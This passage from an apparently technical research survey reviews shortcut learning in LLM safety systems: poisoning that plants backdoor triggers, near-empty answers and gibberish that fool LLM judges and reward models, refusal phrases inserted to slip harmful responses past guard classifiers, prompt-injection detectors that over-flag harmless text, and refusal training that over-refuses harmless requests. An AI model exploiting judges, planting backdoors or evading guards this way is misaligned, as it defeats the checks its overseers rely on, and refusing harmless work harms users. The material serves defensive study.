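*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines transfer using a model's *refusal direction*, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. This direction may explain why a trigger might work on many prompts but only one model. If many of a model's refusals depend on the same direction, a string that shifts the model's activity away from it can affect all of them, but the string may not have that effect in another model.

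### Triggers planted in training data

Earlier studies of planted triggers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would be impractical for large models because they train on so much text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain string. In models of every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that text.

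The linear score offers a possible explanation, because a token's weight changes only when training reaches an example that contains the token. Adding clean documents that lack the trigger therefore does nothing to correct the trigger's weight. In a deep network, all texts share most of the weights, so training on clean text can also change the response to a trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data, a similar trigger slowly became less effective.

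The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it. The clean examples were still important because they taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

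Anthropic notes that the pretraining result comes from simple triggers with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted triggers survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that some triggers survived this training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, a far larger share than in the earlier study. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks and almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so standard tests would not have exposed them.

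People who download models face a similar risk from adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a model for a particular task. Public websites host hundreds of thousands of them, and users often install them after only a quick check. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant triggers in adapters.

### Triggers left in fine-tuning data by accident

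A shortcut can arise without an attacker if leftover web markup, a template or a date happens to accompany one label in a fine-tuning dataset and the model learns to use it. Mateos Salles and colleagues imitated such accidents in the LoRA experiments described earlier by adding dates, country names or HTML tags to texts of one class. A single token then determined almost every answer.

In LoRA, the added weights form an adapter, which represents the change to each large weight table as the product of two thin tables. The adapter's *rank* is the width of the thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers and a rank-64 adapter trains about 524,000, compared with 16.8 million in the full table.

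A higher adapter rank made models rely more on a single token but usually helped when the tokens equalled a tenth of each affected text. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest this is because a small adapter has little room to memorise a weak cue, while a large one can better combine a strong cue with the rest of the text.

They measured reliance as the gain in accuracy, compared with clean texts, when the tokens accompanied the same class as in training. With the larger number of tokens, the smallest model's gain on film reviews fell from 20 percentage points at rank 1 to 7 at rank 64, but on a set of commonsense questions it stayed at about 10 points. In another model at rank 1, the gain was between 11.5 and 11.7 points whether the tokens came at the beginning, at the end or in random places. The type of token mattered somewhat more than the position, with gains of 8.3 points for countries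 and 11.5 for dates.

This measure can make an accurate model look safer than it is. A model that gets 97% of clean texts right can gain at most 3 points from the tokens, even if it would follow them whenever they contradicted the text. The advantage on film reviews was under 1 point for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but 12 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion. Longer training reduced the smallest model's advantage at rank 1 from 20 points to 5. Putting a token in texts of every class, as in the one-token experiment, is a better test of whether the token controls the answer.

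Mateos Salles and colleagues propose detecting such cues by checking the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each token. They calculate the entropy of these weights, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens and low when concentrated on a few. In one example, the entropy was about 6.9 for a text with added dates and 7.6 for one without them. They recommend investigating the data if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's. Lower entropy is only a warning sign, because shorter texts or a few highly informative words can also cause it.

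Cleaning the data by having a language model paraphrase the texts reduced manipulation's success rate from 50% to 19%. Paraphrasing removed markup and stray punctuation, but often kept names and dates because they looked like part of the meaning. In eight tests where more than three quarters of the added tokens remained, manipulation succeeded 62% to 85% of the time.

### Near-empty answers that judges accept

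Developers increasingly use language models as judges, which can score an answer, choose between two or rank several (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*). In one common arrangement, the judge receives a question, a correct reference answer and a response from the policy, and decides whether the response matches the reference. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, so the judge acts as a reward model.

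Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and were little more than generic phrases that introduce a solution. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting them as correct, even though nobody had tried to attack it.

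The researchers then gave other judges ten near-empty answers to questions from five sets, three of them in mathematics. The answers were punctuation, blank space or generic openings in several languages. The table shows how often the judges accepted these answers, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
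| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The worst case matters because a policy can exploit a single answer that works. General-Verifier rejected most of the strings almost every time but accepted one 87% of the time on a set of competition problems.

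The Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters judged answers well and had fairly low error rates, but larger Qwen models accepted more near-empty answers. One possible reason is that a capable judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. One result that fits this explanation is that hiding the question reduced the largest Qwen model's error rate from 88% to 0% on school arithmetic. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the largest Qwen model's average error rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%.

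To fix this, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 new answers, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judging examples and trained two new judges. The smaller one accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. It agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. The training data contained none of the ten test strings, so the judge had learned a more general rule.

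The new examples account for only part of the improvement. Training the same Qwen model on the ordinary examples alone, which produced Multi-sub RM, had already reduced the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the new examples had its clearest effect on the worst-case error rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

"AdvJudge-Zero" applied Zhao and colleagues' repair to Omni-Judge and tested it on a wider range of strings. The judge still accepted 15% of strings it had not seen in training. Training on a more varied collection of strings reduced this to 10%.

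How often a string fools a judge also depends on the judge and on whether the string replaces the answer or is added to it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that replacing the whole answer produces the highest error rates. Adding a string to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 28% to 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time. Judges that output a score directly, instead of writing a verdict, resisted simple patterns. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), a similar attack changed at most 20% of any judge's verdicts, and none for three of the five judges. A rule that looked for a fixed marker failed every time, so replacing a judge with a rule is not necessarily safer.

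A policy can exploit a weakness only if it sometimes writes text that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates this risk from how often a policy writes a given kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. In the study's setup, if 4% of responses are of that kind and the judge accepts a tenth of them, the policy gets about one undeserved reward per training step. Over 300 steps, the total is about the number of undeserved rewards it took for a policy to exploit a judge with a deliberate loophole. A mild weakness triggered by text the policy often writes may therefore matter in training even if one that looks more alarming in a test never does.

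### Nonsense that reward models prefer

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that reward models can also give very high scores to meaningless text. They trained a language model to produce nonsense, using only a reward model's scores as feedback, and compared its outputs with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. They tested two versions of this method on two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

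| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Mean score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random nonsense | -3.4 | -7.9 |
| Optimised nonsense, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimised nonsense, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Depending on the reward model and the version, between 93% and 100% of the optimised texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random nonsense almost never did, so the reward models don't simply overrate unfamiliar text.

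In one of the Llama tests, Zhang and colleagues cut the texts short and scored what was left. The first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. A constant effect per token cannot explain these scores, and an audit that tests only single tokens or short strings could miss such a pattern.

It is unclear whether these texts exploit a learned prior. Generic openings often come before correct solutions, so a judge could have learned to associate the two, but this nonsense has no known link to good answers. The nonsense may instead exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights, like the "adversarial bugs" found in image classifiers.

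Ordinary training is also less likely to find such texts, because developers commonly penalise a policy for moving too far from its original way of writing. Zhang and colleagues switched this penalty off and designed their method to search outside normal language. The policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run exploited phrases that were already a normal way to begin an answer, so it could find them without either change.

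## Safety classifiers that judge by keywords and refusal phrases

A safety classifier often has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text that uses many of the same words. Developers usually build these classifiers by fine-tuning a language model on tens of thousands of labelled prompts and responses. Other language models generate much of this text, so a classifier can learn their writing patterns, just as models trained on SNLI learned the habits of the workers who wrote its sentences.

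### Where the examples come from

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guard models. It has 86,759 training examples, of which 37,976 pair a prompt with a response. Some prompts come from real conversations or human annotators, but *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 generated 85% of the training examples.

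Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers re-sorted any that didn't match the intended label. Human annotators checked 500 examples and agreed with 95% of GPT-4's labels for refusal but only 82% of its labels for harmful responses.

A model with safety training (an *aligned* model) refuses most harmful prompts, which makes harmless responses to them easy to collect. Developers get harmful responses from models without this training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, for Alibaba's guard models. Ghosh and colleagues built NVIDIA's Aegis2.0 dataset with an older Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests. This left them with too few refusals, so they had a newer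 model write 5,200 safe replies to harmful prompts.

When one kind of model writes most of the harmless responses and another writes most of the harmful ones, any difference in their style predicts the label. Refusal phrases are the most obvious difference, but tone, length and formatting could also predict it. The split between models is less clear in WildGuardMix, where the same group of models wrote both kinds of response. But telling these models to refuse or comply also tied refusals closely to the harmless label.

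Developers have dealt with part of this problem. Rao and colleagues included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Qwen3Guard's developers and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) also paired related prompts with opposite labels, a method that a later section examines. Such pairs can teach a model to ignore misleading words in prompts, but not in responses.

### Question words and alarming words

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that give away the labels of prompts. They scored each pair of a word *w* and a label *y* (safe or harmful) by its *local mutual information*:

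LMI(*w*, *y*) = P(*w*, *y*) · log [P(*y* | *w*) / P(*y*)]

The logarithm is large if the label is much more common when the word is present than overall. Multiplying it by P(*w*, *y*), the frequency with which the word and label occur together, gives more weight to common words. Suppose half of all prompts are safe. If a word appears in 20% of prompts, and 80% of those prompts are safe, it scores 0.16 × log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.075. A word that appears in 1% of prompts scores only 0.007, even if all of those prompts are safe. The measure therefore finds cues that are common in the training data but can miss a rare word that perfectly predicts the label.

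In WildGuardMix, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and four short words common in questions. Safe prompts in the dataset were typically questions and harmful ones tended to be commands, but phrasing a request as one or the other has little to do with whether it is harmful.

Tasawong and colleagues then tested two guard models, WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, and NemoGuard, trained on Aegis2.0. They made meaningless strings from the 100 words most associated with harm. Compared with strings of random words, both models generally flagged more of these strings as the strings got longer. They also added words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard wrongly accepted up to 135 of these prompts, and WildGuard up to 20. Their scores on the same benchmark suggest that, without the added words, NemoGuard would have missed about 40 and WildGuard about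 5.

These tests are somewhat artificial. Nonsense made of alarming words might still justify suspicion, and adding as many as 100 words to a short prompt changes it a great deal.

Tasawong and colleagues also compared six guard models on six public test sets. The table gives WildGuard's results. *Recall* is the share of harmful prompts it flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. The two middle columns show how much of the average safe prompt consisted of words associated with each label in WildGuard's training data.

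| Data | Safe-associated words | Harm-associated words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | | |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

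WildGuard was most precise on XSTest, whose safe prompts had the most familiar mix of words. On ORBench, about six in ten of the prompts it flagged were harmless. This is consistent with WildGuard relying on keywords, but the test sets also differ in other ways. ORBench tests over-refusal, and Tasawong and colleagues used only its hard subset of safe prompts. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains.

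XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard does more than count keywords. In XSTest's harmful prompts, 36.2% of the words were associated with safe prompts and 13.5% with harmful ones, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of these prompts.

To reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords without retraining it, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words in each prompt. This removes most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, so the shuffled prompt's score is an estimate of the keywords' influence. They then subtracted part of that score from the original one:

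adjusted score = score of prompt - *α* · *λ* · score of shuffled prompt

Here *λ* depends on the proportion of keywords in the prompt, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. Moving the threshold also trades precision against recall. The best setting improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 1.2 percentage points.

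Some of the keywords evidently helped WildGuard classify prompts correctly. Subtracting their influence removes this help without improving the model's understanding of prompts, so Tasawong and colleagues recommend dealing with shortcuts during training instead.

### What the counts teach about refusals

Tasawong and colleagues studied only prompts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a more specific shortcut in how guard models judge responses. They first counted the labels of responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner family of guard models.

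| Type of response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

The labels are reasonable, since a genuine refusal gives no harmful help. But WildGuardMix has no examples of responses that count as refusals and are still harmful, such as one that declines and then provides the dangerous information anyway. A learner that trusted its counts would conclude:

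P(harmless | refusal) = 10,651 / 10,651 = 100%

P(harmless | compliance) = 2,294 / 10,635 = 22%

Taken literally, the first line means that a refusal is always harmless, whatever else the response contains. A more cautious learning method might add one imaginary harmful refusal and one imaginary harmless one, so that neither has zero probability. The odds that a refusal is harmless would then be 10,652 to 1.

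Suppose a response contains a refusal phrase followed by dangerous instructions, and such instructions are 1,000 times as common in harmful responses as in harmless ones. If the learner treats the phrase and the instructions as separate pieces of evidence, as a naive Bayes spam filter would, it divides the odds that the response is harmless by 1,000. That still leaves odds of almost 11 to 1 in favour of harmless, so it lets the response through.

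With GR-Train's counts, the odds that a refusal is harmless start at 19,636 to 114, or about 172 to 1. The same instructions lower them to about 1 to 6, and the learner flags the response. Only 0.6% of the refusals in GR-Train are labelled harmful, but in this example they are enough to reverse the verdict. Neural networks don't calculate odds this way, but a network that treated all of WildGuardMix's refusals as harmless would incur no penalty on them in training.

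### The refusal-phrase experiment

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families on harmful responses from public test sets. They inserted a short refusal at the start, middle or end of each response and changed nothing else. The original and edited responses formed *counterfactual pairs*, texts that differ as nearly as possible in only one feature. Since the harmful content remained, a change of verdict from harmful to harmless was a mistake.

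The experiment used three refusal sentences based on the most common ones in WildGuardMix. It also used three control sentences: one that introduced the requested information, one that mentioned safety without refusing, and one that stated an unrelated fact. The controls showed whether a guard was reacting to the refusal or just to an extra sentence.

Their main measure, the *detection failure rate*, is the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of the three refusals changed the verdict from harmful to harmless:

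failure rate = responses flagged at first but passed with at least one refusal / all harmful responses

A guard can fail this way only on responses it had already flagged, so its failure rate cannot exceed its original recall. The table shows results for refusals at the start of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

| Guard model | Parameters | Original recall | Failures with refusals | Failures with controls |
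|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner | 1 billion | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 1 billion | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 8 billion | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 8 billion | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
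| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4 billion | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's exact failure rate was 37.72%, compared with 0.71% for the controls. It had flagged only 67.38% of the harmful responses before the refusals were added, so the refusals got 56% of the flagged responses past it. One of the three sentences was enough to produce all of these failures. For the larger LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard models, the failure rate with refusals was only about two percentage points higher than with the controls, a difference of roughly six responses. The evidence for a shortcut in these two models is therefore much weaker, at least when the refusal comes first.

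On a second test set from Aegis2.0, WildGuard's failure rate varied little with the position of the refusal. It was 55% with refusals at the start, 56% in the middle and 59% at the end. The smaller LlamaGuard failed 39% of the time with refusals at the end, although it had caught only 49% of the harmful responses before refusals were inserted. Feng and colleagues report control results only for the start of the response, so some failures in other positions may be due to the insertion itself.

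WildGuard responded to more than individual words. When the researchers cut one refusal down to a fragment that no longer expressed a refusal, the fragment caused no failures. Progressively more complete versions produced failure rates of 5%, 10% and 21%. For a second refusal that began with an apology, the rates were 7%, 16% and 38%. Three refusals with other wordings also misled every guard the researchers tested them on. Trying all six wordings instead of three raised the smaller GuardReasoner's failure rate from 22% to 28%, so testing only three can understate the risk. Blocking a few exact phrases would miss many other ways to refuse.

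Many of these mistakes occurred even though the guard still classified the response as complying with the request. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guards give a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal. When a sentence changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, it also made the model reclassify the response as a refusal 62% of the time. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was only 19%.

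### Training data and model size

The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2.0 or a dataset derived from it, and refusals misled them barely more often than the control sentences did. The 5,200 safe replies that Ghosh and colleagues added to Aegis2.0 include direct refusals, warnings about consequences, educational information, offers of other help and attempts to change the subject. Training on this variety may make a model rely less on standard refusal phrases as a sign of safety.

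This comparison does not prove that variety prevents the shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues also labelled refusals as safe, so they did not add many examples of harmful responses containing refusals. The Nemotron guards differ from the others in more than their training data, so fine-tuning the same model on both datasets would be a better test. NemoGuard, which was also trained on Aegis2.0, made more mistakes than WildGuard in Tasawong and colleagues' test with safe-associated words, so a dataset that helps with one cue may not help with another.

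Smaller models were generally easier to mislead. Feng and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families, with refusals in three positions on two test sets. The smaller model failed more often in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Its failure rate was on average 6.3 percentage points higher for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for LlamaGuard and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. But WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, failed more often than the three smallest models when the refusal came first, so a large model does not make up for one-sided training data.

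### A repair by switching off parts of the model

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from the seven non-Nemotron guards with a method they call *sparse complementary masking*. They left each model's weights unchanged and learned an on-off switch for each of its *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and each of its *neurons*, which process information at each token.

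The switches divide the model into two parts. One part learns to reproduce the original guard's normal verdicts, and the other learns to reproduce the mistaken ones. If *M* is the set of switches for the first part, the second uses the opposite set, 1 - *M*. Training minimises

loss = 10 · error on normal verdicts(*M*) + error on mistaken verdicts(1 - *M*) + 10 · size of the second part

The last term keeps the second part small, so that it contains few components needed for ordinary work. For most guards, the researchers used 300 examples in which a refusal had changed the verdict and 150 ordinary examples. They then permanently switched off the second part, which contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. The procedure takes a few hours on one graphics processor and does not slow the guard down.

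On WildGuardTest, the average failure rate with refusals at the start fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The researchers set the switches using only refusals at the start, but the average failure rate also fell from 7.7% to 2.3% for refusals in the middle and from 12.2% to 2.8% for refusals at the end. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the repair, the average fell from 17% to 4%. The two GuardReasoner models improved least and still missed 11.7% and 8.5% of responses on WildGuardTest. The researchers tested the repaired guards with the same three refusals they had used to make the repair, so these results do not show how well the repair works for other wordings.

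The repair also increased false alarms. Average recall on WildGuardTest rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, which partly offset the extra false alarms in the average F1 score, so that score fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The published figures imply that the guards wrongly flagged an average of about 52 of the 1,406 harmless responses before the repair and 81 afterwards. For the smaller LlamaGuard, the number rose from about 79 to 168. Part of the improvement may therefore come from some guards flagging more responses in general. The repair was more precise for the larger Qwen3Guard, whose failures fell from 6% to zero while its false alarms rose only from about 69 to 72.

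The guards could still recognise genuine refusals. The five that report refusals separately identified 96.9% of them correctly, down from 98.9%. This suggests that the components a model uses to recognise a refusal can partly differ from those that lead it to treat a refusal as proof of safety.

In WildGuard, the repair worked best when it switched off both attention heads and neurons. Switching off only attention heads left a failure rate of 16%. Switching off only neurons reduced the rate to zero but cut recall on ordinary harmful responses from 67% to 30%. A guard that misses most harmful responses has few correct verdicts that can be reversed, so a low failure rate is meaningful only alongside its recall.

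### Detectors that flag harmless text

The opposite shortcut treats certain words as proof of danger. It is common in detectors of *prompt injection*, an attack that inserts instructions into an AI system's input to make the system act against its operator's wishes. An attacker might, for example, hide the instructions in a web page or email. These attacks often use words that also appear in harmless requests about documents, software or daily life.

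Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call the resulting mistakes *over-defense*. To measure them, they looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in known attacks than in ordinary text. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that were not typical of attacks, leaving 113. Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. They checked the sentences by hand and named the collection NotInject.

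The table shows the share of texts that each system classified correctly. Except for GPT-4o and LlamaGuard 3, all the systems are specialised detectors.

| System | Harmless text with attack words | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
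| LlamaGuard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Meta's PromptGuard flagged more than 99% of the harmless sentences with attack words, but it also flagged 73% of other harmless texts, so those words explain only part of its problem. Their effect is clearer in ProtectAIv2, which wrongly flagged 43% of harmless texts with attack words and 14% of ordinary ones. It also missed more than half of the real attacks. A high score in the first column doesn't necessarily mean a detector is good. LlamaGuard 3 scored well there mainly because it rarely flagged anything, including attacks.

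An early version of InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, correctly classified 75% of the innocent texts in NotInject. Adding attacks in 17 file and text formats to its training data raised the share of attacks it caught from 70% to 76%, but lowered its accuracy on NotInject to 64%.

They then gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot contain an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. Its score on NotInject rose to 87%, and it caught 77% of attacks. Continuing to train the old detector on the new data raised its NotInject score to only 68%. A standard method for reducing shortcuts also raised the score to 87%, but the detector then caught only 66% of attacks.

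Li and Liu tested accidental false alarms, but the same bias could let someone deliberately block legitimate content. If a company's AI assistant discards any document that its detector flags, a person who can comment on a shared file or post a review on a shop's page might keep the assistant from reading that file or page by including a few suspicious words. The added text would not need to contain an attack, so a moderator might see nothing wrong with it. Whether this works depends on how the system divides documents and what it does after an alarm. Quarantining only the flagged passage would do less damage than rejecting the whole document.

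### How far the results apply to frontier laboratories

The guards in these studies are mostly small, publicly available models, and their results on public tests can be misleading. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3Guard, the best overall, classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The new prompts were also a different and perhaps harder mix of attacks, so familiarity with public data may explain only part of the drop. Another guard's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Holding out an entire dataset, as described later in this report, is another way to test whether a guard depends on familiar data. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness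 to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, found that simple changes to the input could mislead most of the 15 guards they tested.

There is less public evidence about the classifiers that protect the most capable commercial models, but Anthropic has reported several figures on how often its classifiers interfere with users. It trains them on synthetic text based on a *constitution*, a written set of rules about what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

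*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new system for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged only 0.05% of live traffic in a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers score real conversations without blocking any. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of all traffic flagged also includes correct alarms, but the two rates will be almost equal if very few requests are harmful.

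Two features of this system could reduce the influence of individual words. The first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity at each token. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens, because one misleadingly high score could otherwise make a whole conversation look harmful. With a ten-token window, a 10-point spike on one token would raise the average by only 1 point.

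The second feature is that the first stage passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them itself. The stronger classifier examines the prompt and response together. In an earlier version with a different first stage, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The second stage can correct false alarms, but it never receives conversations that the first stage wrongly classifies as safe. In the first stage, a shortcut like the one involving refusal phrases would therefore be more serious than one that raises too many alarms.

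Fable 5's original biology classifier was much broader and blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a retrained version had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. To retrain the classifier, the company described harmless uses in more detail in the constitution and created new training data from it. Anthropic did not state what share of harmless biology questions either version blocked.

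Other figures for Fable 5 measure different things. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, Anthropic's early data showed that fewer than 5% of sessions on average switched to a weaker model. That includes justified switches, and the rate could be far higher for people who work in the affected fields. Fortune reported Anthropic's estimate that its restrictions on developing advanced AI would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's support pages say its false-positive rates in September 2026 were lowest for biology, the copying of its models (distillation) and advanced AI development, but give no rates. In these areas, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude has written anything, so users can be charged for a false alarm.

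These figures don't show which cues cause the mistakes. A classifier could have a very low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and still be easy to mislead with a refusal phrase, because few ordinary conversations combine such a phrase with harmful content. Identifying the cues would require controlled tests like those of Feng and colleagues, which outsiders may struggle to run. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when several organisations tried to evaluate Fable 5, its classifiers refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

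## Refusal training that learns the wording of a request instead of its harm

Developers usually train a model to refuse by mixing harmful requests paired with refusals with many ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Few refusals are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the trained model responded safely to about 95% of harmful requests.

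The training loss combines two errors:

loss = *α* · error on refusals + (1 - *α*) · error on helpful answers

A larger *α* makes the model more cautious, but the loss does not specify which part of a request makes it harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains a polite opening, a video and a product endorsement, and training links all of these to refusal.

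Suppose that 40 of 1,000 refused requests ask for a video, and only 2 of 20,000 answered requests do. In this data, 95% of requests for a video are refused. A model that learns this pattern will fit its training data well, but it will also refuse harmless requests, such as one for help filming a birthday party.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues define a *refusal trigger* as the part of a harmful training request that doesn't express harmful intent. Unlike a trigger token, it can be a whole sentence. To extract these triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request, then rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. If GPT-4o refused the rewritten request, they repeated the process. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from a cabinet.

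GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept every person, thing and action, level 2 could drop one of them, and level 3 could drop any number. The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after refusal training with *α* at 0.2. The Llama 3 model was a version modified to refuse very little.

| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
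|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

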